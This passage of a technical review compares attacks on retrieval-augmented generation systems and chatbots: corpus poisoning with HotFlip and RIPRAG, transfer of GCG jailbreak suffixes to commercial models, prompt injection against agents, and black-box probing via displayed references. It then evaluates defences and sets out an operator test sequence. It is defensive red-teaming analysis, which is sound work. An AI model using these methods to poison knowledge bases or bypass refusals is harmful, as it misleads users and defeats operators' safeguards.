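| Surrogate's gradients | 70% | 44% | 30.8% |
| Random replacements | 60% | 44% | 26.4% |

Both causes operate in this example. Because of misalignment, the surrogate's gradients get the passage into the prompt 20 points less often than the target's own. If damage to the language model's reading were the only cause, the two HotFlip versions would reach the prompt equally often. That damage also makes each edited opening 6 points less effective than the unchanged question once it's in the prompt, whereas all four openings would do equally well there if misalignment were the only cause.

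The surrogate version trails the unchanged question by 9.2 points overall, but the share due to each cause depends on which is counted first. Starting from the unchanged question, the lower retrieval rate accounts for 10% × 50% = 5.0 points, and the weaker effect on the answer then accounts for 6% × 70% = 4.2 points. In the reverse order, the lower retrieval rate accounts for 4.4 points and the weaker effect for 4.8. An experimenter should therefore report the two rates as well as any division into causes. The product of the two rates is also only approximate if the language model is unusually easy or hard to mislead on the questions for which retrieval succeeds.

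One more opening, with the original question put back in front of the HotFlip words, would separate the effect of the stray words from the effect of losing the question. If success recovers, the missing question was the problem. If it doesn't, the stray words are harmful in themselves.

Both HotFlip versions should use the same search effort and replace the same number of tokens. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025), a paper on defences for retrievers, attributes HotFlip's low success in its tests to a limit of 30 candidate tokens and 30 iterations, which the researchers set to save computing time. Stronger encoders needed more iterations. If the true-gradient version stopped after 30 steps and the surrogate version ran for thousands, any difference in success could come from the search effort as well as the gradients.

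An experimenter can measure the effect of damaging the text alone by making random replacements without checking the score. To measure what the gradient adds to the search, they would also need a random search like the one Su and colleagues ran.

No published study has all of these parts. PoisonedRAG compares the unchanged question with true gradients and includes a test with fixed retrieval. RIPRAG compares the unchanged question with a surrogate but leaves out the retrieval rates. Li and colleagues measured only retrieval in their transfer tests. The developers of a RAG system could run the whole experiment on it because they have its parameters and can record each stage.

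### Learning from success or failure alone

RIPRAG's own attack avoids surrogates by learning from the target's answers. The attacker knows only that the target is a RAG system, but can add documents to its collection and ask it questions. An open language model, Qwen3-8B, writes a document for each question. The attacker adds it to the collection, asks the question and checks whether the system gives the desired answer. The attacker then uses the results to train Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely.

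The reward for a document is

R = 0.8 × success + 0.2 × similarity

Success is 1 if the target gives the attacker's answer and 0 if it doesn't. Similarity ranges from 0 to 1 and uses BM25 to score the words that the document shares with the question, but it is 0 if the document doesn't contain the attacker's answer. A failed document can still earn up to 0.2, which gives the training some direction before the first success.

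A common training method compares each document only with others written for the same question. If they all fail or all succeed, the comparison provides almost no training signal. Xi and colleagues instead compare rewards across a whole batch of questions. Suppose a batch has two questions, and both documents for one earn 1 while both for the other earn 0. The rewards don't differ within either question, but across the batch the successful documents are 0.5 above the average and the others 0.5 below.

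With one planted document, RIPRAG succeeded for 73.4% of questions in the naive setting and 74.1% in the complex one, averaged over the same 12 combinations. These rates are about twice those of the no-gradient version. In a simpler attack, a language model is given feedback on whether its last document worked and asked for a better one. This attack reached 52.9% in the complex setting, but it has no results for DeepSeek. On the other three models, RIPRAG averaged 81.4% and the no-gradient version 39.6%.

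Feedback from the target seems to explain most of RIPRAG's gain. In a test with Qwen3-8B and three planted documents, removing the success reward lowered RIPRAG's results to about the level of the no-gradient version on two datasets and well below it on the third.

| Dataset | RIPRAG | RIPRAG without the success reward | PoisonedRAG without gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 72% | 48% | 52% |
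| HotpotQA | 82% | 76% | 75% |
| MS MARCO | 78% | 20% | 48% |

Removing the similarity reward did even more harm, with success falling to 9%, 24% and 6%. The training apparently needed both.

The documents also suggest that poor style may not explain every HotFlip failure. Many of the published examples repeat the same sentence or contain leftover writing instructions. One successful document correctly gives two authors' birth years as 1859 and 1933, but then says the one born in 1933 was born first. Clumsy and even contradictory text can change an answer when it states the desired answer plainly and the attacker has been able to test what works.

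Training took about one hour on a graphics processor, compared with about three for the HotFlip version. Against DeepSeek, it also cost about $0.70 per instance in usage fees. The bigger drawback is that training exposes the attacker. The earlier version of the paper estimates that it takes hundreds to thousands of rounds of planting a document and asking a question, which the operator could notice or limit. A surrogate attack doesn't touch the target system until its passage is finished, so the trained attack achieves its higher success rate by assuming much more access.

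## Transfer of optimised suffixes between language models

In a related attack, the attacker tries to make a language model answer requests it would normally refuse. The attacker writes the harmful request in plain words and appends a suffix, a short string of tokens chosen to make the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing. Attackers usually find the suffix with GCG, the descendant of HotFlip. The first studies reported that suffixes optimised on open models often worked on hidden models too, which seems to conflict with the near-zero transfer rates between encoders.

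### The early reports

In 2019, Eric Wallace and colleagues used gradients to find short token sequences, which they called triggers, that pushed a language model towards a chosen output. They reported triggers that carried over from one model to another. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced GCG and applied the idea to chatbots trained to refuse. (This is a different group from the one behind PoisonedRAG.)

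"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" optimised suffixes on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco, then tested them on closed models of the time with 388 harmful requests. The table shows how often each model complied.

| Target | Request alone | Request asking for a "Sure, here's" opening | Best short suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 5.7% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
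| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 13.1% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

The paper's text gives slightly higher rates for two models, 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4. In the last column, a request counts as a success if any of four suffixes produced a reasonable attempt to comply. Three of the suffixes were short, and the fourth was those three joined together. PaLM 2 also gave eight answers to each prompt, and one compliant answer counted as a success.

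The column for a single short suffix is a fairer comparison with the request alone, and still shows gains of about 46 percentage points on GPT-3.5 and 27 on GPT-4. Picking the best of three suffixes afterwards inflates these gains somewhat, but is very unlikely to explain most of them. Unlike many of the high transfer rates in retrieval, these gains remained when compared with a control.

### Thirteen open models

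Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the experiment with 13 open models. They used the same three groups of source models as Zou and colleagues and made three suffixes with each group. They used a classifier, Llama Guard, to judge whether each answer was harmful, instead of a less reliable check for certain phrases. They reported how much the suffixes raised the rate of harmful answers compared with the request alone, counting any decrease as zero.

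Some suffixes transferred to MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, but the average gain was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β. The test favoured the attacker because it used the same requests that the suffixes were optimised on.

All three of those models had learned from comparisons between better and worse answers, a method called preference optimisation. Suffixes transferred poorly to them and to the three other models in the study trained this way. Meade and colleagues found that suffixes generally transferred more easily to models that had only learned to imitate example answers, although OpenChat-3.5-7B was an exception.

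Ordinary safety tests can miss this difference. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama 2 model to imitate the answers of Llama2-7B-Chat. Without a suffix, it gave harmful answers to an average of 0.2% of requests across five test sets, compared with 0% for the original. They conclude that such training teaches a model to refuse but does little to protect it against suffixes. The models in the wider comparison also came from different developers and had different amounts of safety training, so it is not a controlled experiment.

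Transfer was poor partly because the models were hard to attack at all. Suffixes optimised directly on Llama2-13B-Chat raised its rate of harmful answers by only 4 points on average. When the researchers optimised suffixes on the 7B and 13B versions together, two of the three produced no harmful answers from either model. A failure to transfer between these two models is therefore weak evidence of how similar they are.

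Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They argue that GCG does not reliably find transferable suffixes for preference-trained models, though they don't claim that none exist.

### Repeated requests and newer models

Many models sometimes comply with a harmful request if the user sends it again. To allow for this, Luo and Han (2026) gave the plain request and the suffix attack 15 tries each in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*. They used GCG suffixes made on Vicuna and Llama 2 and counted a request as a success if any try worked. The table leaves out those two source models.

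| Target | Plain request | With GCG suffixes | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 40% | +18 |
| GPT-3.5 | 56% | 99% | +43 |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 15% | +8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5% | 2% | −3 |

GPT-3.5 is again by far the easiest target, but it also complied with more than half of the plain requests. The test used 100 requests, so the gain on GPT-4o is less than two standard errors and could be due to chance. On Claude Sonnet 4, the suffixes did no better than asking repeatedly. Another attack, which combines a suffix with a hand-written template, succeeded 44% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4. The template was not tested alone, so the suffix's contribution is unknown.

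Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, studied attacks with a different goal. They hid instructions in the emails and files that an AI agent reads, and counted an attack as successful when the agent carried out the attacker's action, such as sending an email. They used GCG to optimise the text around each instruction on Qwen3-4B, then kept only the cases that had worked at least sometimes on that model.

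On three larger Qwen3 models, the attacks succeeded in 22% to 36% of trials, compared with 48% to 61% on the source model. On GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, they succeeded in less than 2% of trials. The highest rate outside the Qwen family was 7.7%, on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The attacker's instruction remains readable in these texts, so some of the success within the Qwen family may not depend on the optimised tokens. On Qwen3-4B, a plain instruction worked about 25% of the time in a messaging environment and 20% in a banking one, but almost never in the other two. The gradient may not have contributed much either. In two of the environments, a version of GCG that proposed replacement tokens at random succeeded about 33% of the time on Qwen3-4B, compared with 25% for the version that used the gradient.

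There is less evidence from models released in 2026. Luo and Han say that attacks of all kinds had near-zero success against the strongest commercial models in pilot runs, but they give no rates. They also attacked two smaller models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to test combinations of defences. The combinations reduced the success of five attacks, two of which used optimised suffixes, by 85% to 100% on average. These figures don't show how well a suffix transfers to either model without defences.

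*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) uses a search that evolves readable strategies and encodings instead of gradient-built suffixes, so it offers only a rough comparison. Prompts evolved on earlier generations of Google's Gemma produced harmful answers from Gemma 4 in 1.4% to 2.8% of trials. Gemma 4 failed to refuse in 14% to 18% of trials, but most of those answers were harmless. The first version of the paper reported the higher figures as the transfer rate. Counting every non-refusal as a success can therefore overstate transfer several times over.

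### What predicts transfer

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) looked inside four open models for quantities that predict when a suffix works. They made 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, or 10,000 per model, and tried each suffix on the other 99 requests. Most of their results therefore concern transfer between requests on a single model.

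The analysis relies on a "refusal direction". A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a text. Subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones gives a direction that earlier research had linked to refusal. The researchers measured three things:

- how strongly the request alone activates this direction;
- how far the suffix pushes the activations back along it;
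- how far the suffix moves them sideways, at right angles to it.

Suppose the refusal direction is (1, 0), a request has activations (4, 1), and adding a suffix changes them to (1, 3). Without the suffix, the request's activation along the refusal direction is 4. The push is 4 − 1 = 3, and the sideways shift is 3 − 1 = 2.

The push was the most consistent predictor of success. When the researchers tested it alone, an increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 on Llama 3.2 and 35 on Llama 2, with Qwen 2.5 and Vicuna in between. These factors would raise a 1% chance of success to about 3.5% and 26%. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one mattered much less. It multiplied the odds by at most 1.9 and explained less than 5% of the variation in success on any model.

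The statistical model with all three measures and their interactions explained 69% of the variation on Qwen, 59% on Llama 2, 50% on Vicuna and 19% on Llama 3.2. Requests that activated the refusal direction more strongly were harder to attack on Qwen, Llama 2 and Vicuna. The sideways shift had a smaller effect, positive on two models and negative on the other two.

These correlations are strong, but the push away from refusal is close to the outcome itself, since a model pushed that way will refuse less. Measuring the push also requires the model's activations, which a hidden target does not provide.

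Ball and colleagues tested transfer between only one pair of different models. Suffixes made on Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen more often than the reverse. The push again predicted success from Llama to Qwen, multiplying the odds by about 3.8, and the measures together explained 35% of the variation. There were too few successes from Qwen to Llama to find any significant predictor.

Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, compared more models and asked whether attacks transfer more between models with similar internal representations. Within a family, they did, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between similarity and transfer on the main measure (1 would mean identical rankings). Between families, the correlation was −0.34, so more similar models tended to show slightly less transfer. Three other similarity measures gave the same pattern. The paper proposes shared representations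 as the general cause of transfer, but the negative correlations between families don't fit that explanation.

### A model and its fine-tuned copy

In *TrapSuffix*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open models to resist suffix attacks. The training steers the attacker's search towards certain rare tokens, so that the search either fails or leaves recognisable traces in the suffix. Suffixes optimised on the original models had reported success rates of 89% on Qwen 2.5, 38% on Llama 3 and 81% on Vicuna, but 0% on each model's fine-tuned copy.

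The success rate of zero depends partly on an unusual definition, because Du and colleagues don't count a harmful answer as a success if the suffix contains one of the rare tokens. When they ran the same attack directly on the defended models, it produced 91 harmful answers to 300 requests, but all 91 suffixes were traceable, so the reported rate was still zero. The definition probably matters less for suffixes made on the original models, which the paper elsewhere classes as untraceable. Suffixes made on the defended models sometimes worked on the originals, but at low rates.

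Wertheizer and colleagues found a similar drop using a defence that makes a model's representations of harmful requests less like another model's. Attacks developed on other models succeeded 36% of the time on the original Mistral-7B and about 1% on the defended version. But when they removed only the part of the training that reduces similarity, transfer still fell to zero, and the model refused many more harmless requests. The drop is therefore weak evidence that similarity had caused the transfer.

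### How suffixes compare with passages for encoders

In both settings, further training can stop an attack that worked on the original model, even when the training was not meant as a defence, as with Contriever-ms. Transfer within a model family is also unreliable in both settings. It was substantial among the Qwen3 models but negligible between the two Llama 2 models.

Suffixes, like HotFlip passages, can fit the source model too closely. When Zou and colleagues tracked a suffix during optimisation, its success on hidden models rose at first and then fell, even as its success on the source models kept improving slightly.

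The difference in task may explain much of the difference in transfer rates. A planted passage has to outrank nearly all of a large collection, while a suffix only has to get one model to comply instead of refusing. Suppose a model refuses when its activation along the refusal direction is above 1.5, and a request scores 4. A suffix that lowers the score by 6 on the surrogate but only 3 on the target could still succeed, because the target's score would fall to 1. If stronger safety training raised the target's starting score to 6, the same suffix would leave it at 3 and fail. This would fit the poor transfer to preference-trained models, although refusal in a real model is unlikely to depend on a single threshold.

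Chatbots may also resemble one another in ways that help a suffix transfer. Their developers train them to refuse similar requests, often in similar words, whereas encoders have no comparable behaviour to suppress. Zou and colleagues suggest that shared training data also helped, since Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers and suffixes optimised on it worked well on GPT models. But suffixes optimised only on Vicuna did almost as well on PaLM 2 (31.7%) as on GPT-3.5 (34.3%), although the comparison is uneven because PaLM 2 gave eight answers per prompt. GPT-3.5 may simply have been easy to attack, as its answers to plain requests in the later test suggest.

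Unnatural text does less damage in a suffix than in a planted passage, because the request in front of it stays intact. A suffix can still make the prompt hard to interpret. When Zou and colleagues joined three suffixes, GPT-4 more often responded with requests for clarification, and the success rate was lower than with the best short suffix. Garbled suffixes are also easy to filter. In Luo and Han's tests, a perplexity filter cut the success rate of one suffix attack on GPT-3.5 from 94% to 2%, but did not reduce the success of the attack that used a hand-written template.

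## What a failed transfer attack says about a system's security

If HotFlip passages optimised on an open encoder fail against a RAG system, that result covers only those passages, that surrogate and the queries in the test. Even for the same kind of attack, if no planted passage worked on any of 100 randomly chosen queries, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The larger problem is that a different attack, or the same attack with more effort, may succeed.

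### A search that stopped too early

*RAGPart & RAGMask* shows how much the effort put into an attack matters. Its attacks added text to irrelevant documents so that a retriever would return them for a known question. The HotFlip attack used each encoder's own gradients, so its failures could not be due to a surrogate. The table gives retrieval success rates on Natural Questions.

| Attack | Contriever | ANCE | Multilingual E5 | GTE Large |
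|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 87% | 61% | 18% | 10% |
| Question copied into the document | 78% | 68% | 73% | 63% |
| AdvRAGgen, a fluent rewrite by a trained language model | 91% | 79% | 81% | 70% |

Judged by the first row alone, the two encoders on the right look fairly safe. Yet simply copying the question into the document worked most of the time on both. The paper attributes the low HotFlip figures to its cap of 30 candidate tokens and 30 iterations. In a smaller test on Multilingual E5, it let the search run longer:

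| Iterations | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval success | 16% | 50% | 50% | 78% | 82% | 88% | 88% | 90% |

A tester who stopped at 30 iterations would have reported that the encoder resisted the attack. The 30-iteration search tried at most 900 replacements per document. Zhong and colleagues tried up to 500,000 per passage, though they had the harder goal of getting passages retrieved for many unseen queries.

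Passage length can matter too. When Zhong and colleagues attacked the token-by-token retriever ColBERT, 50 passages of 50 tokens succeeded for 11.5% of queries, while passages of 250 tokens succeeded for 20.1%.

### A poor surrogate or an unsuitable method

A transfer attack can miss a serious weakness if the surrogate is badly chosen. Passages optimized against Contriever almost always failed on Contriever-ms, even though Contriever-ms was easy to attack with its own gradients. The failures reflected a difference between the two models rather than resistance to attack.

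An attack may also fail because its method suits the system badly. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark includes two attacks, Phantom and AgentPoison, that try to make a RAG system refuse any question containing a trigger phrase. On Natural Questions, with Contriever and cosine similarity, Phantom never succeeded and AgentPoison succeeded 99% of the time. With the dot product instead of cosine similarity, Phantom's success rate rose to 97%. The comparison is uneven because AgentPoison has the advantage of choosing its own trigger phrase. Even so, a team that had tried only Phantom on the cosine-similarity system would have badly overestimated its resistance to such attacks.

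### A test sequence

The operator can usually run the encoder, read its gradients and record every stage, which an outside attacker can't do. A useful test uses this access.

1. Attack the system's own encoder with its own gradients. A surrogate attack with the same method and effort will rarely do better, so this gives an approximate upper bound on transfer.
2. Optimise passages on several open encoders, including a relative of the system's own, and plant the finished text. The gap between this result and the first shows how much protection the attacker's ignorance of the encoder currently provides.
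3. Plant the same passages without the optimised words, then with only the question copied in, and finally run the queries with nothing planted. These controls show how much of the success came from relevance, from the question's wording or from the language model's own errors.
4. Have a strong language model write fluent false passages, and test one passage per question as well as several. This attack needs no gradient, so a mismatch between encoders can't protect the system from it.
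5. In every run, log separately whether the passage got past the retriever, whether it got past the reranker, and whether the answer changed. Otherwise a failure at one stage can hide a weakness at another.

In the first step, the search should use the system's real similarity measure, keep the false claim fixed, and continue until its success rate levels off. A search that can replace every word overstates the danger of a readable false claim reaching the prompt. When Zhong and colleagues kept a conspiracy claim at the start of each passage, ten passages succeeded for 59.6% of queries on Contriever, compared with 98.1% when the search could replace every word.

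An operator who rents a commercial encoder cannot get its gradients but can request embeddings and try random replacements, though this takes many more trials than using gradients.

The fourth step can also be run too weakly. Zhang and colleagues first used GPT-4o mini to write the false texts for PoisonedRAG, and the version that opens each text with the plain question changed 62% of answers on Natural Questions. When they used GPT-4.1 instead, against the same target system, it changed 84%, even though the retriever returned slightly fewer of the false texts.

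Testers can also use separate logs of retrieval and answering to judge what might happen after an upgrade. In the same benchmark, the HotFlip version of PoisonedRAG, with false texts written by GPT-4, changed 63% of answers when the target's language model was GPT-4 and 82% when it was GPT-4.1. Retrieval was equally successful in both cases. A system that stops an attack only at the answering stage therefore needs a new test whenever its language model changes.

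The table lists common results and their likely causes. These are starting points for further checks, since two causes can operate at once.

| Observed pattern | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The white-box attack fails, but its success rate is still rising when it stops | The search stopped too early | Add iterations, candidates or planted passages |
| The white-box attack levels off near zero, but a copied question gets the passage retrieved | HotFlip is the wrong method | Try a stronger optimiser, and judge the system by the fluent attack |
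| The white-box attack works, but the retriever does not return the transferred text | The encoders respond differently to the edits, or split the text into different tokens | Try other surrogates and compare the effects of single edits |
| The transferred text does no better than its unoptimised control | Any success comes from relevance | Start from a less relevant passage |
| The retriever returns the passage, but the reranker drops it | The optimised words do not mislead the reranker | Send a fluent passage through the reranker |
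| The passage reaches the prompt but works only after a paraphrase | HotFlip damaged the language | Expect a fluent version to do better |
| The answer stays correct even when the planted passage is the only one in the prompt | The claim is missing, or the model relies on its own knowledge | Ask a reader what the passage claims |
| The passage works alone but not beside genuine ones | Genuine evidence outweighs it | Plant several passages, and test subjects with little genuine text |
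| The same wrong answer appears with nothing planted | The model makes the error by itself | Leave the question out of the attack's successes |

### Filters for unnatural text

A perplexity filter removes text that a language model scores as too unlikely. It works well on badly garbled passages. Zhong and colleagues found that likelihood scores from GPT-2 separated ten of their HotFlip passages from Wikipedia text almost perfectly.

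The filter did much worse in the benchmark on passages that are mostly readable. On Natural Questions, it raised no false alarms but missed every PoisonedRAG passage, including the versions with HotFlip openings. On HotpotQA, it caught all the AgentPoison passages, which contain an optimised trigger, but wrongly flagged 7% of legitimate texts.

*RAGPart & RAGMask* reports average perplexities that help explain the difference. Unaltered documents averaged 143 on Natural Questions, while HotFlip documents averaged 989 for Contriever and 5,726 for ANCE. Documents with the question copied in averaged 119 and the fluent AdvRAGgen rewrites averaged 74, so by this measure both were more natural than the unaltered text. The under-run HotFlip attack on Multilingual E5 averaged only 113. A filter that removes high-perplexity text is unlikely to catch these last three.

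### Vector length and word matching

Some attacks on dot-product retrievers depend on unusually long embeddings, and the operator can cap the length. Zhong and colleagues tried several caps on Contriever:

| Length allowed | Attack success | Clean queries with a relevant result |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 99.4% | 56.7% |
| 2.25 | 7.2% | 52.4% |
| 1.75 | 0.6% | 53.4% |
| 1.50 | 0.2% | 52.2% |
| Length ignored (cosine similarity) | 0.0% | 49.8% |

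Capping the length at 1.75 lowered ordinary accuracy about half as much as ignoring length did, but an attacker who knew about the cap could design the passages to account for it.

The benchmark also tested a filter that deletes texts with long embeddings, and the filter missed every PoisonedRAG passage on Natural Questions. But the benchmark normally ranks by cosine similarity, which ignores embedding length, so probably few of the passages had unusually long embeddings. The result is therefore weak evidence about how the filter would perform in a system that ranks by dot product.

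Adding a word-matching retriever such as BM25 should also stop many garbled passages, although Zhong and colleagues tested BM25 only on its own. Combining the two kinds of search did little to stop MIRAGE's fluent documents.

### Partitioning and masking

RAGPart and RAGMask are defenses meant to stop a few planted words from determining a document's rank. RAGPart cuts each document into fragments, embeds them separately and averages the embeddings in different combinations. It runs a search with each combination and keeps the documents that appear most often.

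Suppose a document has five fragments. The fragment with the planted words has a similarity of 1.0 to the query, and the other four have 0.1. Each of the ten possible combinations of three fragments averages 0.4 if it includes the planted fragment and 0.1 if it doesn't. A genuine document that scores 0.5 in every combination would rank higher in all ten searches, even if the document with the planted words would score higher when each document is scored as a whole.

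RAGMask works on documents the retriever has already found. It hides one short segment at a time and measures the similarity again. If hiding a segment lowers the similarity by more than a set threshold, RAGMask deletes that segment. It then reranks the shortened documents.

On Natural Questions, RAGPart with five fragments in combinations of three reduced AdvRAGgen's average success over the four encoders from 80% to 5%, and HotFlip's to almost zero. But the share of clean queries that retrieved at least one relevant document also fell, from 74% to 49%. The paper describes both defences as preserving the retriever's usefulness, which is hard to reconcile with a drop of 25 percentage points.

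How much RAGMask reduces success on clean queries depends on its settings. In a test on FiQA with 25-token segments and a threshold of 0.05, success on clean queries fell only from 74% to 71%, while AdvRAGgen's success fell from 95% to 9%. Part of the drop in AdvRAGgen's success may have another cause, because the attack succeeded only 57% of the time even at a threshold of 0.5, where RAGMask should delete almost nothing.

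Both defences work only if the document would not be retrieved without the planted words. *RAGPart & RAGMask* acknowledges that neither can stop a false statement that directly addresses the question, such as one that puts Mount Everest in Spain. The retriever can still rank such a text highly because it measures similarity to the question, not truth.

### GuardRAG

*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a different clue, the similarity between planted passages. An attacker who plants several passages for one question usually gives them nearly the same content, so their embeddings lie close together. GuardRAG retrieves ten passages instead of five, removes near-duplicates and groups the rest by similarity. It then deletes the most suspicious group of at least three passages, treating groups as more suspicious if they are large, tightly packed and similar to the query.

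The table shows results with five planted passages per question. The ranges cover three datasets, and the last column averages over six language models.

| Attack | Planted passages removed | Legitimate passages removed | Answers still changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG without gradients | 95% to 100% | 3% to 10% | 0.8% to 8.0% |
| PoisonedRAG with HotFlip | 87% to 99% | 1% to 8% | 5.7% to 16.2% |
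| POISONCRAFT | 98% to 99% | 0% to 1% | 2.2% to 4.5% |

Without a defence, the first of these attacks changed 23% to 40% of GPT-4o's answers and 77% to 87% of Llama-2-13B's. GuardRAG worked slightly less well against the HotFlip version, apparently because HotFlip's edits moved the passages for the same question further apart. On Natural Questions, the average distance between them was 0.52 with HotFlip and 0.38 without it. The edits can therefore help an attack get past GuardRAG, even though the stray words they introduce might trigger a perplexity filter.

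GuardRAG can also flag legitimate passages as an attack because they agree with each other. With no planted passages, it discarded 11.4% of legitimate passages, and the system answered 90% of questions correctly. When Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages, it discarded 35.6%, and accuracy fell to 72%. Several news outlets reporting the same event could plausibly cause the same problem.

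An attacker who knows about the defence can make the passages less alike. Jiao and colleagues simulated an attacker who wrote 15 candidate passages per question and used GuardRAG's own output to choose the best five. This attack changed 23% of answers, compared with 77% without the defence. One or two planted passages can't form a suspicious group, so GuardRAG offers little protection against attacks such as RIPRAG that can succeed with a single document.

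### Defences compared on one benchmark

Results from separate papers are hard to compare because the attacks and datasets differ. Zhang and colleagues tested seven defences on the same 100 questions from Natural Questions. The table shows how often PoisonedRAG changed the answer, and how many answers were correct when the attack was run without gradients. With no attack and no defence, 82% of answers were correct.

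| Defence | Changed, no gradients | Changed, HotFlip | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 64% | 27% |
| Perplexity filter | 60% | 63% | 27% |
| Vector-length filter | 61% | 64% | 27% |
| Paraphrasing the question | 62% | 63% | 25% |
| InstructRAG: the model explains how the texts support its answer | 57% | 56% | 39% |
| AstuteRAG: the model combines the texts with its own knowledge | 58% | 57% | 39% |
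| RobustRAG: the model answers from each text separately, then combines the answers | 31% | 28% | 43% |
| TrustRAG: clustering, then the model's own knowledge | 5% | 6% | 68% |

TrustRAG performs best by far here, but it can reduce accuracy when the collection contains plenty of good evidence. Zhang and colleagues added 30 correct texts per question to a version of the collection. On that version, one gradient attack no longer succeeded, and the undefended system answered 97% of questions correctly. With TrustRAG, accuracy fell to 71%. In the logs, TrustRAG often deleted every retrieved text, so the language model had to answer from what it learned in training.

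The extra texts were themselves an effective defence. Adding five per question cut the success rate of the gradient-free version of PoisonedRAG from 62% to 11%, and adding 30 cut it to 3%. These results probably overstate what an operator could achieve, because each added text began with the exact question. CorruptRAG-AK, a fluent attack designed to make each planted text effective by itself, still succeeded 50% of the time with five extra texts and 20% with 30.

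### Hiding the encoder

Keeping the encoder secret prevents an attacker from using its gradients directly, and HotFlip passages made on other encoders have mostly failed. But secrecy gives much less protection against fluent text written for a known question. *RAGPart & RAGMask* trained AdvRAGgen with feedback from Contriever, and its documents worked on the three other encoders 70% to 81% of the time. Copying the question, which requires no encoder, worked 63% to 73% of the time. AdvRAGgen did only 7 to 11 points better than copying on each of these encoders, so most of its success may have come from knowing what the user would ask.

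An attacker can also learn from the system's output. *CtrlRAG* (Sui, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses the reference passages many RAG systems display and needs neither the encoder nor a surrogate. The attacker starts with a false document that already appears among the references, removes one word, plants the shortened version beside the original and compares their ranks. If the shortened version ranks at least as high, the word is a candidate for replacement, and the attacker uses a language model to find alternatives that fit the sentence.

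Against this attack, the operator would do better to limit how quickly outsiders can add documents and see the effect. To check each word of a 30-word document, the attacker needs about 30 extra versions, before trying any replacements. An unusual number of near-identical uploads or repeated queries on the same subject would be warning signs. Hiding the order of the references would make each test less informative, although Sui and colleagues also describe a variant that only needs to know whether the document appeared.

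Secrecy may not last, either. Tamber and colleagues cheaply copied two commercial encoders, although they did not test attacks on the copies. Replacing a leaked encoder requires recomputing every document's embedding. Approval of the system should therefore depend on how it performs when the attacker knows the encoder and how it performs against the fluent attack, with secrecy counted as an additional obstacle.
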